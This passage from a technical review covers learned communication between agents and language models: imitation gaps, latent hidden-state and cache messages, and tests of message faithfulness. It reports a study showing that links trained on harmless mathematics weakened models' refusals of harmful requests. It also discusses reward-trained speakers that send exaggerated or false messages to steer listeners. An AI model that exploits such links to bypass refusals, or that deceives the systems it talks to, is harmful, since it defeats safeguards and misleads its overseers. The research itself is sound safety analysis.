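When the sender is learning too, the sender and receiver also have to discover a code. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and that without this reward the sender stops sending it. Chauhan and Bera measured the effect with two robot arms that move an object together, only one of which can see the target. With a hand-designed code of four symbols, the arms succeeded 94% of the time. When they had to learn what the four symbols meant, they succeeded 56% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 49% without messages. Success with a learned code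 rose to 86% when the receiver started with the weights of another receiver that had trained on the hand-designed code. The two bits carried by four symbols were therefore enough, and most of the difficulty was in finding a code from scratch.

### Information only the teacher has

Sometimes the teacher's behaviour depends on things the student cannot observe. Two situations may look identical to the student even though the teacher acts differently in each. The student then cannot copy the teacher exactly, however much it trains, and the resulting loss of performance is called the *imitation gap*.

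Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, split the student's error into two parts:

E D(T ‖ p) = E D(T ‖ T̄) + E D(T̄ ‖ p)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E is the average over situations. T is the teacher's action probabilities, and p is the student's. T̄ is the average of T over all the situations that look the same to the student. Training can reduce the second part to zero by making p equal to T̄, but the first part remains.

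Corners, a task in *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), is a simple example. An agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach one of the four corners. The teacher knows which corner and walks straight there. The student sees only its own position and its previous move. At the start, T̄ gives each corner a probability of a quarter, so the part of the error that training cannot remove is 2 bits. The best imitator sets off towards a random corner, and after one step it can work out from its position which way to continue. It should therefore succeed about 25% of the time, and plain imitation reached 24%.

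The student could do much better by visiting the corners one after another, which takes at most 28 of the 60 steps allowed. But it cannot learn this from the teacher, because the teacher never goes to a wrong corner.

RAIL avoids the problem by hiding the private information from the teacher while the teacher is learning. One encoder compresses the teacher's observation and another compresses the student's. Training pulls together the two codes for the same moment and pushes apart codes for different moments. Information that only the teacher has cannot make the codes agree, so it tends to disappear from them. The teacher learns its policy from its own code by reinforcement learning, and the student then uses the same policy with the student's encoder.

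The team tested this on three more tasks. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells and the student only the three in front of it, so the student has to turn to look for obstacles. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where five boxes are in a room, while the student has a camera. In QuarterCheetah, which uses a simulated runner, the student sees only the right half of the video image. The table gives the student's total reward for QuarterCheetah and its success rate for the other tasks.

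| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| SITT (penalises the teacher for behaviour the student can't match) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| Student's own reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| RAIL with encoders also trained on reward | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1,899 |

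DAgger corrects the student in the states it visits, but the corrections still come from a teacher with private information. In Corners and TunnelVision, students that learned without a teacher did far better than students that imitated one. The last row shows why RAIL does not let the reward adjust the encoders. When the reward could adjust them, the teacher's encoder evidently started encoding private information again, and the student could no longer imitate the teacher.

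Two further checks support this explanation. When the researchers gave students the same information as the teacher, all the imitation methods compared with RAIL matched or came close to their teachers. In Corners, the researchers also trained a separate network to recover the target from RAIL's teacher code at the start of an episode. It was right 25.4% of the time, which is about chance, while a similar network recovered the agent's position perfectly.

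RAIL closes the gap partly by making the teacher worse, which does not show up in the success rate in Corners. A teacher that knows the target corner reaches it in four steps, while one that has to search needs 4, 12, 20 or 28 steps even on the best tour, depending on the target, or 16 on average. A two-bit message naming the corner would let the student walk straight there, so RAIL makes most sense for information that nobody can send when the student needs it. It also requires observations from both agents at the same moments during training. In all four tasks, the student can make up for what it cannot see by searching, turning or combining several images. RAIL would help less in a task where this is impossible.

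A compressed policy, like a teacher that the student imitates, can depend on information the student lacks. In TunnelVision, a message might correctly convey "go up if the cell above is free", but a student facing right cannot check that cell. The maze messages worked because they gave the student the missing positions of the wall and the goal, and because neither changed during the episode.

Imitation can even discourage a student from looking for information it could find. Dai and colleagues studied models that answer questions about small details in large images. The teacher receives an enlarged section of the image, while the student receives the whole image and can zoom in. Before imitation training, the student zoomed in on every question. After training with any of four published methods, it zoomed in on between 7% and 59% of questions and agreed with false claims 14 to 28 percentage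 points more often. The teacher never needs to zoom in, so its answers show how to answer confidently but not how to look for the evidence first. LEAP, their own method, also rewards the student for zooming in on the section that the teacher saw. For the smaller of two models, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 5.5 points over one of the earlier methods.

Reasoning models can have a similar problem when the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen a reference solution. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), such a teacher could rescue 77% of failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student. But the student cannot copy advice that depends on a solution it doesn't have. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, cites experiments in which the teacher's extra information made reasoning models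 up to 17% worse.

### Finding the cause of a failure

These failures can look the same, because in each case the message is correct and the student does badly. An experimenter can tell them apart with four tests.

1. **Run the student without a message.** If it already succeeds, the message is redundant. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles and succeeded 99.9% of the time in silence, probably because each could feel what the other was doing. Even a perfect message could not improve on this.

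2. **Check whether the information is there.** Train a large separate network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observation and the message. If it fails, repeat the test with the teacher's complete Q-table in place of the message. Success with the table means that the encoder dropped something important. Failure with both suggests an imitation gap, which the experimenter can confirm by giving the student the teacher's observations, as Mammadov and colleagues did.

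3. **Count how often the student tries the required action.** If the information is there but the action never occurs in training, the problem is exploration. An exact, simple message should then fail as well. Wang and colleagues had found that the hazard was easy to recover from the latent message, and the failure of the one-bit message led them to look at exploration. For a new task, z gives a rough warning before any training.

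4. **Change the reader and keep the messages.** If the student does try the action, the likely remaining cause is that it cannot read the code. A student with more varied training should then do better with exactly the same messages. Xie and colleagues use this kind of replay because any difference between two receivers must come from the receivers themselves.

Exploration is unlikely to have caused the poor generalisation on the four maze patterns, because the training took every possible move into account. The second test, which checks whether a large network can predict the teacher's moves from the messages for unseen goals, would show whether the encoder or the student was responsible. If the network could predict them, the encoder would have kept the necessary information, and the next step would be to train the students on more goals.

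## Messages made of a language model's hidden states

The scout robot in Wang and colleagues' experiment sent 64 numbers directly from its vision network. Language models can also exchange latent messages, using much longer vectors. These messages usually carry a plan for one task rather than a whole policy. The receiver has its own policy, and in the main experiment below it completes more than half of the tasks without any message.

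### What a hidden state is

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector called an *embedding* and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The output of a layer for one token is a *hidden state*, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state depends on the whole text so far. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

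A written token doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. Suppose a model is planning where to look for an egg and gives "fridge" a probability of 0.55 and "cabinet" 0.40. If it writes "fridge", a second model reading the plan has no obvious sign that "cabinet" was almost as likely. The hidden state contains both probabilities, though the second model has to be able to extract them.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods, gives two more reasons to send hidden states instead of text. Text is slow, because the sender has to write it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it all again. Much of the text also makes the message fluent without helping with the task. However, people cannot read latent messages, and most methods need access to the internals of both models, which rules out models that companies offer only as a service.

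### The capacity argument

The most common argument for sending hidden states is that they can carry far more information than tokens. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, estimate that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,960, roughly 2,700 times as many. The argument depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

A token carries at most log₂ V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary. This limit is 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and about 17 bits for the 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 models. Real text carries less per token because much of it is predictable.

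**A hidden state carries as many bits as it takes to store.** The figure of 40,960 is 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. But storage is only an upper limit. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of one vector as

capacity = d_eff · log₂ B

where d_eff is the number of coordinates that are effectively available and B is the number of values that can be told apart in each. The formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur. The result depends heavily on B. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate that hidden states are 236 times as efficient as text for a model whose vectors also have 2,560 numbers. That is the ratio one gets if each number can take only three values, and it is less than a tenth of the ratio in the survey.

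The sending model can't set its hidden states freely, because it computes them from the text it has processed. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states in a small Llama model. The entropy rose with the length of the preceding text, then levelled off at a fixed value for each layer.

A stricter limit applies if the sender writes out a plan and transmits the hidden states it computed while writing. Apart from rounding, the task description and the words of the plan determine those hidden states, so someone with a copy of the sender could recompute them from the text. If the receiver already has the task description, the hidden states therefore can't contain more information, in Shannon's sense, than the written plan.

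Hidden states may still contain more *usable* information than the written plan. The probability of 0.40 for the cabinet is implicit in the plan, but a reader could work it out only by rerunning the sender. Hidden states can save the receiver this computation, but the ratio of 2,700 does not measure that advantage.

**A receiving model can recover a long text from a single vector.** In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the 65,536 bits needed to store the vector.

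That is still a lot for one vector, but the researchers had to optimise each vector separately for its text. According to the same paper, trained encoders rarely compress text more than tenfold without loss. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) also concludes that the high capacity comes from how easily a vector can steer the model's attention, not from a dense encoding of meaning.

The ratio compares one token with one vector, so it applies to whole messages only if text and hidden states get the same number of positions. A text message can be longer. A plan of 400 tokens, for example, has a capacity of about 6,800 bits.

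Even if all the premises held, a channel's capacity would not show that the receiver uses what it gets. Zhang and Emu (2026) also raise this objection in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* Many tasks, like the mazes, need little capacity. A plan of ten steps, each one of 30 possible commands, takes 49 bits to specify exactly, which fits in a short paragraph of text.

### How Interlat works

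In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Interlat method and tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent reads descriptions of rooms and gives commands such as "open", "take" or "heat". A task might be to put a heated egg on a table, and the agent fails if it has not finished after 20 steps. A sender model makes a plan, and a receiver model carries it out.

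In the first step, *extraction*, the sender writes a plan in ordinary text. For each token of the plan, the method records the last layer's hidden state just before the sender picks that token, so a plan of L tokens yields L vectors. In its basic form, the method only replaces the text in the handover and doesn't save the sender any work, since the sender still writes the whole plan.

The receiver gets these vectors in its input, between special tokens that mark the start and end of the message. Its first layer normally takes embeddings, which follow a different pattern from last-layer hidden states, so a small trained network, the *adapter*, processes and rescales the vectors before they reach it. Without the adapter, the receiver wrote fluent text but completed only 4% of the tasks.

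The receiver and adapter train on recorded solutions with a loss of three parts:

L = L(task) + λ_S · L(separation) + λ_A · L(alignment)

The task loss penalises the receiver for giving the correct next token a low probability. This alone might teach it to ignore the message, because the task description often suffices. The separation loss counters this by comparing the receiver's token probabilities for the matched message H and for a mismatched message H̃ from another task:

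L(separation) = −average JS(p(· | H), p(· | H̃))

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which ranges from zero, when two sets of probabilities are identical, to ln 2, or about 0.69, when they do not overlap. For example, if a receiver choosing between "fridge" and "cabinet" gives "fridge" a probability of 0.9 with the right message and 0.5 with the wrong one, the divergence is 0.10. Because of the minus sign, a larger divergence lowers the loss. Du and colleagues report that the receiver did not distinguish the two kinds of message for about the first 2,000 training steps, then abruptly learned to do so.

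A receiver could also make its outputs differ by choosing odd words. The alignment loss discourages this by keeping the receiver's outputs close to those of a model that reads the plan as text. The researchers also made training easier by replacing an opening part of the message, of random length, with the embeddings of the plan's words. Without this replacement, success in familiar settings fell from 70% to 33%.

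### Results on household tasks

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. "Seen" and "unseen" are ALFWorld's two test sets. In the first six rows the receiver belongs to the Interlat system, and in the last two it is a separately trained model.

| Receiver's input | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 0.5B, seen | 0.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
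| Matched latent message | 70.5 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| Plan as text | 64.3 | 62.4 | 54.5 | 47.3 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Mismatched latent message | 61.4 | 61.9 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| White noise | 61.9 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 57.2 |
| Random vectors with the real mean and covariance | 65.7 | 64.9 | 44.5 | 34.3 |
| Model trained with text plans | 67.1 | 64.9 | 57.9 | 50.8 |
| Model trained without plans | 65.7 | 62.7 | 57.1 | 50.3 |

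The larger model's results on seen tasks look like good evidence for latent messages. The matched message raised success by 8 points over no message, while a mismatched one gave no benefit, so the receiver must respond to something specific to the task. However, the separation loss had trained the receiver to react differently to mismatched messages, which it could do by acting worse when given one. The mismatched result may therefore somewhat overstate the importance of the message's content.

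The advantage over text is also smaller than it first appears. The Interlat receiver was trained on hidden states and may be poor at reading text. With a text plan, it did worse than even the model trained without plans. The model trained with text plans is probably the fairer comparison. It completed 67.1% of the seen tasks, which reduces the latent message's lead from 6 points to 3.

The results on unseen tasks are harder to explain, because the small model completed 57.5% of them with the real message and 57.2% with white noise. Over three runs of 134 tasks, that is a difference of one task in 402 attempts. The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether the noise replaced the message or was added to it. If it was added, the small model may still have been able to use the message. If it replaced the message, the content of the real message made almost no difference on these tasks.

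The larger model gives clearer evidence because the researchers replaced the entire message with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real messages but contained no plan. Success on unseen tasks was 64.9% with the random vectors and 65.4% with the real message. On seen tasks the gap was 5 points, so the message's content seems to have helped mainly in familiar settings. But the same replacement cut the small model's success on unseen tasks to 34.3%, and no simple explanation fits both models.

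A receiver that has always trained with a message may do better when it gets something plausible in the message's place than when it gets nothing, whatever the content. This would explain why some kinds of noise work better than no message, and why comparing a message with no message can exaggerate the value of its content.

Du and colleagues suggest that latent messages make the receiver explore more thoroughly, because they preserve several possible plans at once. With the larger model, successful runs on seen tasks averaged 9.4 steps with latent messages, 8.8 with text and 10.2 with no message. Since runs were longest without a message, longer runs don't show that the receiver is using one. A receiver that solves more of the long tasks will also have a higher average.

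With the adapter, a model can evidently use messages from another model family if it has trained on them. A Llama receiver trained on messages from Qwen completed 71.4% of unseen tasks, about as many as with messages from a Llama sender (70.9%). But a Llama model trained with text plans reached 70.8%, so latent messages had no clear advantage over text in this comparison.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, ordinary training with written reasoning won overall:

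| Method | All problems | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent message | 36.9% | 40.1% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Trained with written reasoning | 38.4% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 15.1% |
| Trained without it | 36.3% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Du and colleagues emphasise the hardest problems, where the latent message was ahead by less than a point. They suggest writing commits a model to one line of reasoning, which helps with easy problems and hurts with hard ones. The gap shrinks as the problems get harder, which fits their explanation. But the latent message was also barely better than training without any written reasoning, so the evidence for their explanation is weak.

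### Compression to eight vectors

A full Interlat message has about 440 vectors, and the sender takes 9.2 seconds to produce it. To shorten it, Du and colleagues trained another sender that writes no text. After each step, a small projection turns the sender's last hidden state into its next input, and the sequence of hidden states becomes the message. The message's length is fixed in advance at between 8 and 128 vectors.

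The receiver and adapter stay frozen during this training, so the new sender has to produce messages they can already use. Its loss again has three parts. The first penalises the sender if the receiver gives the correct next token a low probability. The second compares the receiver's probabilities under the short and full messages, with more weight on tokens where the full message reduced the receiver's uncertainty. The third pushes the average direction of the short message's vectors towards that of the full message's vectors, after the adapter has processed both.

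This is student feedback, as in the mazes. The receiver's behaviour also replaces the usual reconstruction loss, so the short message does not need to contain enough to rebuild the long one.

| Message to the 7B receiver | Seen | Unseen | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 s |
| 128 vectors, trained sender | 68.1% | 62.9% | 2.25 s |
| 8 vectors, trained sender | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 s |
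| 8 vectors, untrained sender | 64.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 s |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% | – |

On seen tasks, eight vectors kept about half of the full message's advantage over no message, and the sender produced them 46 times as fast. On unseen tasks, success was slightly lower with eight vectors than with no message, and less than a point higher with 128. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so the short message may not have done any harm. But the claim that compression preserves performance holds only for seen tasks.

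Eight vectors occupy far fewer positions than the original plan of roughly 440 tokens, but they take about 60 times as many bits. Each vector has 3,584 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the message takes about 459,000 bits, while the plan takes about 7,600 bits as text. The method saves computing time, which matters when both models run on the same machine, but text would be quicker to send over a slow connection.

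### Sending the cache instead

Other methods send the *key-value cache*, which holds two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in every layer. The model uses these to find and retrieve information when it processes later tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the cache holds about 74,000 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 in the last hidden state.

Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS needs no training because all its agents are copies of the same model. The sender first runs up to 80 reasoning steps by feeding its last hidden state back as input, with a fixed matrix converting it to the format of an embedding. The receiver then places the sender's entire cache in front of its own. On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS raised accuracy by up to 14.6%, generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens, and ran about four times as fast as agents that exchange text.

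Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that the receiver's output is the same as if it had processed the sender's inputs and internal steps itself. The proof doesn't show that the receiver benefits from the cache. The sender's internal steps involve no random choices, so the question and the sender's instructions completely determine the cache. A receiver that has the same question gets the results of the sender's computation but no new facts. This may be why Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, found that on standard benchmarks a cache from a different question usually worked about as well.

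*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models. Both models read the same question, and a trained network combines their caches layer by layer and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate in each layer can block this addition, because some layers do worse with the extra information. Both models remain frozen. The sender writes no plan, so the message contains only its reading of the question. Average accuracy was 3% to 5% higher than with text messages. In one test with two small models, an answer took 445 milliseconds, compared with 1,596 for text and 308 for the receiver alone.

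*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects different models without training. It calculates a rotation that aligns the sender's last hidden states with the receiver's input space. This method had the best or joint best score in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

### Refusals lost through a trained link

A trained link between two models can weaken behaviour unrelated to its training task. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with models that normally refuse harmful requests. They connected the models with small networks, called *links*, that turn the sender's hidden states into input vectors for the receiver. They trained the links only on about 1,900 harmless mathematics examples, using a loss that favoured a high probability for the reference answers, and kept the language models frozen.

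The researchers then gave the systems harmful requests from four standard test sets and scored how far they complied, on a scale from 0 to 100. They tested three layouts: a planner and a solver; a chain of planner, refiner and solver; and two experts who report to a summariser. For comparison, they also ran each layout with text messages. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train the links on harmless mathematics.

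| Layout | Text messages | Links trained on reference answers | Links trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and solver | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

Compliance rose in all three layouts when the links were trained on reference answers. Checking task performance would not have revealed the problem. In the first layout, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 51.5% to 65.3% when the link replaced text.

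The loss occurred at the start of the reply. In the first layout, the probability that the receiver began with a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone, 0.84 when it received text, and 0.29 with the trained link. With an untrained link it was 0.94, so the training caused the drop, rather than the use of vectors itself.

The receiver could still refuse. When the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Sorry", the compliance score fell from 31.1 to 1.6, and forcing a five-token refusal at the start lowered it to zero. This fits earlier findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

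Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded completing tasks but did not reward preserving refusals. The link could therefore learn to produce vectors that push the receiver towards answering any request. In Tenedini and colleagues' Mountain Car experiments, a rare behaviour disappeared because it contributed little to the average loss. Refusals contributed nothing to the loss in Huzaifa and colleagues' training, because the data contained no requests that called for a refusal.

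The reinforcement learning results partly support this explanation. Those links also trained only on harmless mathematics, yet compliance was much lower, and accuracy on the mathematics problems was higher in all three layouts. A lack of harmful examples therefore does not explain the whole effect. The first training method pushes the receiver to reproduce, token by token, reference answers that all begin by solving the problem. Reinforcement learning instead scores the receiver's own replies, which may put less pressure on how they begin. The experiment does not test this, and the tests of refusal openings cover only the first layout. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger systems is unknown.

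The damage seems to be reversible. Retraining deliberately compromised links with rewards for refusing harmful requests and solving harmless problems lowered the average compliance score from 70.3 to 4.8 without changing the language models.

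## What makes a message faithful, and how to test it

The trained links made the models better at mathematics but weakened their refusals, so good results on a task do not guarantee that a message contains what it should. A message is *faithful* if its content matches what the teacher knows about the task. In the mazes, the teacher's knowledge is its table of Q-values. The message's content is harder to determine, because its five numbers have no meaning until they are interpreted. A researcher therefore has to choose a reader, such as the decoder, and compare its result with the teacher's table using some measure of distortion. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a message can be faithful about the best action in every cell but not about the size of the Q-values.

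A message can be faithful without being true, useful or used. A message is *true* if its content matches the world, *useful* if the student does better with it than without it, and *used* if it changes what the student does.

### Four messages in a corridor

In the three-cell corridor, the correct Q-values are 1.36 (left) and 1.88 (right) in A, and 1.76 and 2.00 in B. Suppose a badly trained teacher has swapped the two values for A. A message that decodes to exactly this table is faithful but false, and a student that follows it walks into the wall. If compression swapped the two values back, the message would be true and useful but unfaithful. The same fault would ruin the message of a teacher with a correct table, so nobody could rely on it.

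Now suppose the teacher is right but the student has a bias that adds 0.4 to the value of going left. In A it still goes right, since 1.76 is less than 1.88. In B it compares 2.16 with 2.00 and goes left. An encoder trained on the student's success could fix this by raising the value of going right in B to 2.50. The student then reaches the goal, but the message no longer matches what the teacher knows and can mislead anyone who uses the numbers for another purpose. For example, an adviser who can give advice only once should give it in A, where the gap between the two values is 0.52. With the altered table, the adviser would choose B, where the gap now seems to be 0.74.

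Finally, a student may receive a correct table but not act on it. It may be unable to read the message, or it may have processed the message and acted on something else. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts the second case as listening, but the student's behaviour may be the same in both cases.

| Case | Faithful | True | Used | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken teacher, accurate message | Yes | No | Yes | No |
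| Mistaken teacher, error that cancels the mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exaggerated value for a biased student | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate message that the student ignores | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The reader of a message has to be fixed before we test whether the message is faithful, and preferably should have had no part in training the encoder. If we could choose how to interpret the message afterwards, any message that works would count as faithful. The exaggerated value would count, for example, because we could say that the encoder and this student share a convention in which 2.50 stands for 2.00.

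### Does training on reward make messages less faithful?

The biased student suggests that it can. A loss based on the student's success rewards any distortion that leads to better actions, and nothing in it ties the message to the teacher's table.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, calculated how far this can go in a simple game. The game has nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. Each object's reward is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. A listener who doesn't know these values has to choose among three of the objects. The speaker knows the values and can send one message, such as "green is worth 2", which the listener believes.

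One speaker chooses messages only to make the listener's beliefs accurate, an objective similar to a reconstruction loss. Another chooses them according to the reward the listener can expect, which is similar to using student feedback.

| Speaker's aim | True messages | Reward in the current choice | Average reward over all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward in the current choice of three | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
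| Reward with all nine objects on offer | 53% | – | 0.95 |
| The same, always sending the best message | 100% | – | 1.28 |

When the reward-based speaker considered only a single choice by the listener, it more than doubled the listener's reward, mostly by exaggerating. If the best of the three objects was a circle, it might overstate the value of circles. The listener then chose well but was left with a false belief that would mislead it later. Even a version of the speaker that always sent the best available message was truthful only 49% of the time, so the false messages were not just due to carelessness.

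The same calculations also provide the strongest evidence for training on reward. When the reward-seeking speaker had to consider all nine objects and always sent the best message, it never sent a false one. Its listener did far better than one paired with a speaker that aimed only to improve the listener's beliefs, because that speaker was always truthful but often said something irrelevant. Wieczorek and colleagues likewise found that student feedback made the decoder's reconstructions of the mazes more accurate.

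The effect depends on what else constrains the message. A false value that helps with one decision tends to hurt others, so a message that has to serve many decisions, or many students with different biases, can be distorted less. A reconstruction loss also limits distortion. When Wieczorek and colleagues removed that loss and kept the feedback, the messages lost information. But the average reconstruction error can be low even when a few entries are exaggerated. The game of Sumers and colleagues involves no learning, so it shows which messages are best for a given aim but not which ones a trained encoder would find.

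### Signalling and listening

Current tests of whether a student uses a message come from research on agents that invent their own codes. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where messages depend statistically on what the sender observes or does, from *positive listening*, where some message changes the receiver's behaviour.

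Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal their actions even when their messages never reach the other agent. Two agents played a game in which each round had new, random payoffs. Both saw the payoffs, exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. One agent's symbols clearly indicated its next action. With two actions per agent, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own action was 0.20. It was still 0.20 when the researchers replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the receiver.

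The signalling was a by-product of the network's design. Each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its symbol, and these layers sorted situations by the action each called for. Even an untrained output attached to these layers produced symbols that correlated with the action (0.17). The correlation almost disappeared (0.03) when the agents had separate networks for actions and symbols. The symbols were also of little use to the receivers, which could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

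Latent messages consist of the sender's hidden states or come directly from them, so they nearly always depend on what the sender observed. Positive signalling is therefore weak evidence of communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) likewise warns that a receiver may ignore even informative messages.

Positive listening is also "a relatively weak demand", according to *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), which adds a stricter version. By the original definition, a receiver listens if a single message changes its behaviour in any way, even for the worse. The robot that steered differently when its one-bit message changed, but always entered the same corridor, would meet this definition.

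A common way to test for listening is to remove the message and see whether the receiver does worse. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this, because a network trained with messages may fail without them even if they never contained anything useful. They recommend changing the message instead and measuring how the receiver's action probabilities shift.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar measure at the same time:

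influence = D( p(a | m, s) ‖ Σ p(m′ | s) · p(a | m′, s) )

Here m is the message sent, s is the receiver's situation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum averages the receiver's behaviour over all the messages m′ that the sender might have sent. Suppose two messages are equally likely, and the receiver goes right with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.5, and each message has an influence of 0.53 bits. If the receiver goes right with probability 0.9 after either message, the influence is zero.

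Holding the situation fixed is important because the same message can require opposite actions. For example, if the message gives the goal as the middle of a corridor, students at opposite ends must move in opposite directions. A measure that pools all situations would show no connection between such a message and the action.

Jaques and colleagues rewarded the sender for influencing the receiver, in two games where agents gather apples from a limited supply. In one game, the best setting trained the messages on the influence reward alone. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence has to be useful to the receiver, because it learns only from its own reward and can ignore messages that don't help. Agents that were more open to influence did earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. However, the argument requires a receiver that keeps learning, and a student with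 frozen weights cannot learn to ignore a bad message. It also requires the same sender and receiver to meet repeatedly, since they note that lying might benefit the sender in a single encounter.

### A causal audit of latent messages

Zhang and Emu adapted these ideas to language models. They studied LatentMAS, in which the receiver gets the sender's key-value cache, and changed only the message while keeping the receiver, its prompt and its decoding settings the same. The receiver answered each question under four conditions:

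- without a message
- with the *right message*, which the sender made for this question
- with *another example's message*, which the sender made for a different question of the same benchmark and which had about the same length
- with its *own message*, which the receiver made for this question using the same amount of computation.

Differences in accuracy between these conditions separate several possible benefits.

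| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Right message minus no message | Overall effect of communication |
| Another example's message minus no message | Effect that does not depend on this question |
| Right message minus another example's | Value of content about this question |
| Right message minus the receiver's own | Value of having a separate sender |

The first difference is always the sum of the next two, because the accuracy with another example's message cancels out. Zhang and Emu also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the receiver's predictions. They measure positive listening by comparing predictions made with the right message to those made with no message, and influence by comparing predictions made with the right message to those made with another example's. To measure signalling, they test whether they can tell from the message if the sender's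 own answer was correct.

They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The effects are in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Questions × runs | Overall | Another example's message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
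| 4B, MATH-500 | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The small net difference in the first row combines two larger, opposing effects. Receiving a message apparently disrupted the smaller model, and the right content made up for most of the damage. In 300 attempts, the model gave 18.5 fewer correct answers with another example's message than with no message, but only three fewer with the right message, so the right content recovered 15.5 answers. (The halves arise because each attempt averages over four messages from other examples.) The 95% intervals for both the loss of 18.5 and the gain of 15.5 exclude zero.

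On MATH-500, the same model solved nine more problems out of 60 with messages. Five of these gains also occurred with messages about other problems, so only four depended on the right content. The interval for this effect is wide, from 0.42 to 12.50 points.

With the larger model, both parts of the GSM8K result changed sign, so the right content seemed to do harm. Only the point estimates reversed, however, and a difference of −2.29 points in 120 attempts is less than three answers. The content effect on MATH-500 was less than one answer in 40 for this model, and its interval includes zero, as do those for ARC-Challenge. The intervals reported for content on GSM8K and MATH-500 are all too wide to rule out an effect of more than one point, so these results don't show that content is irrelevant either.

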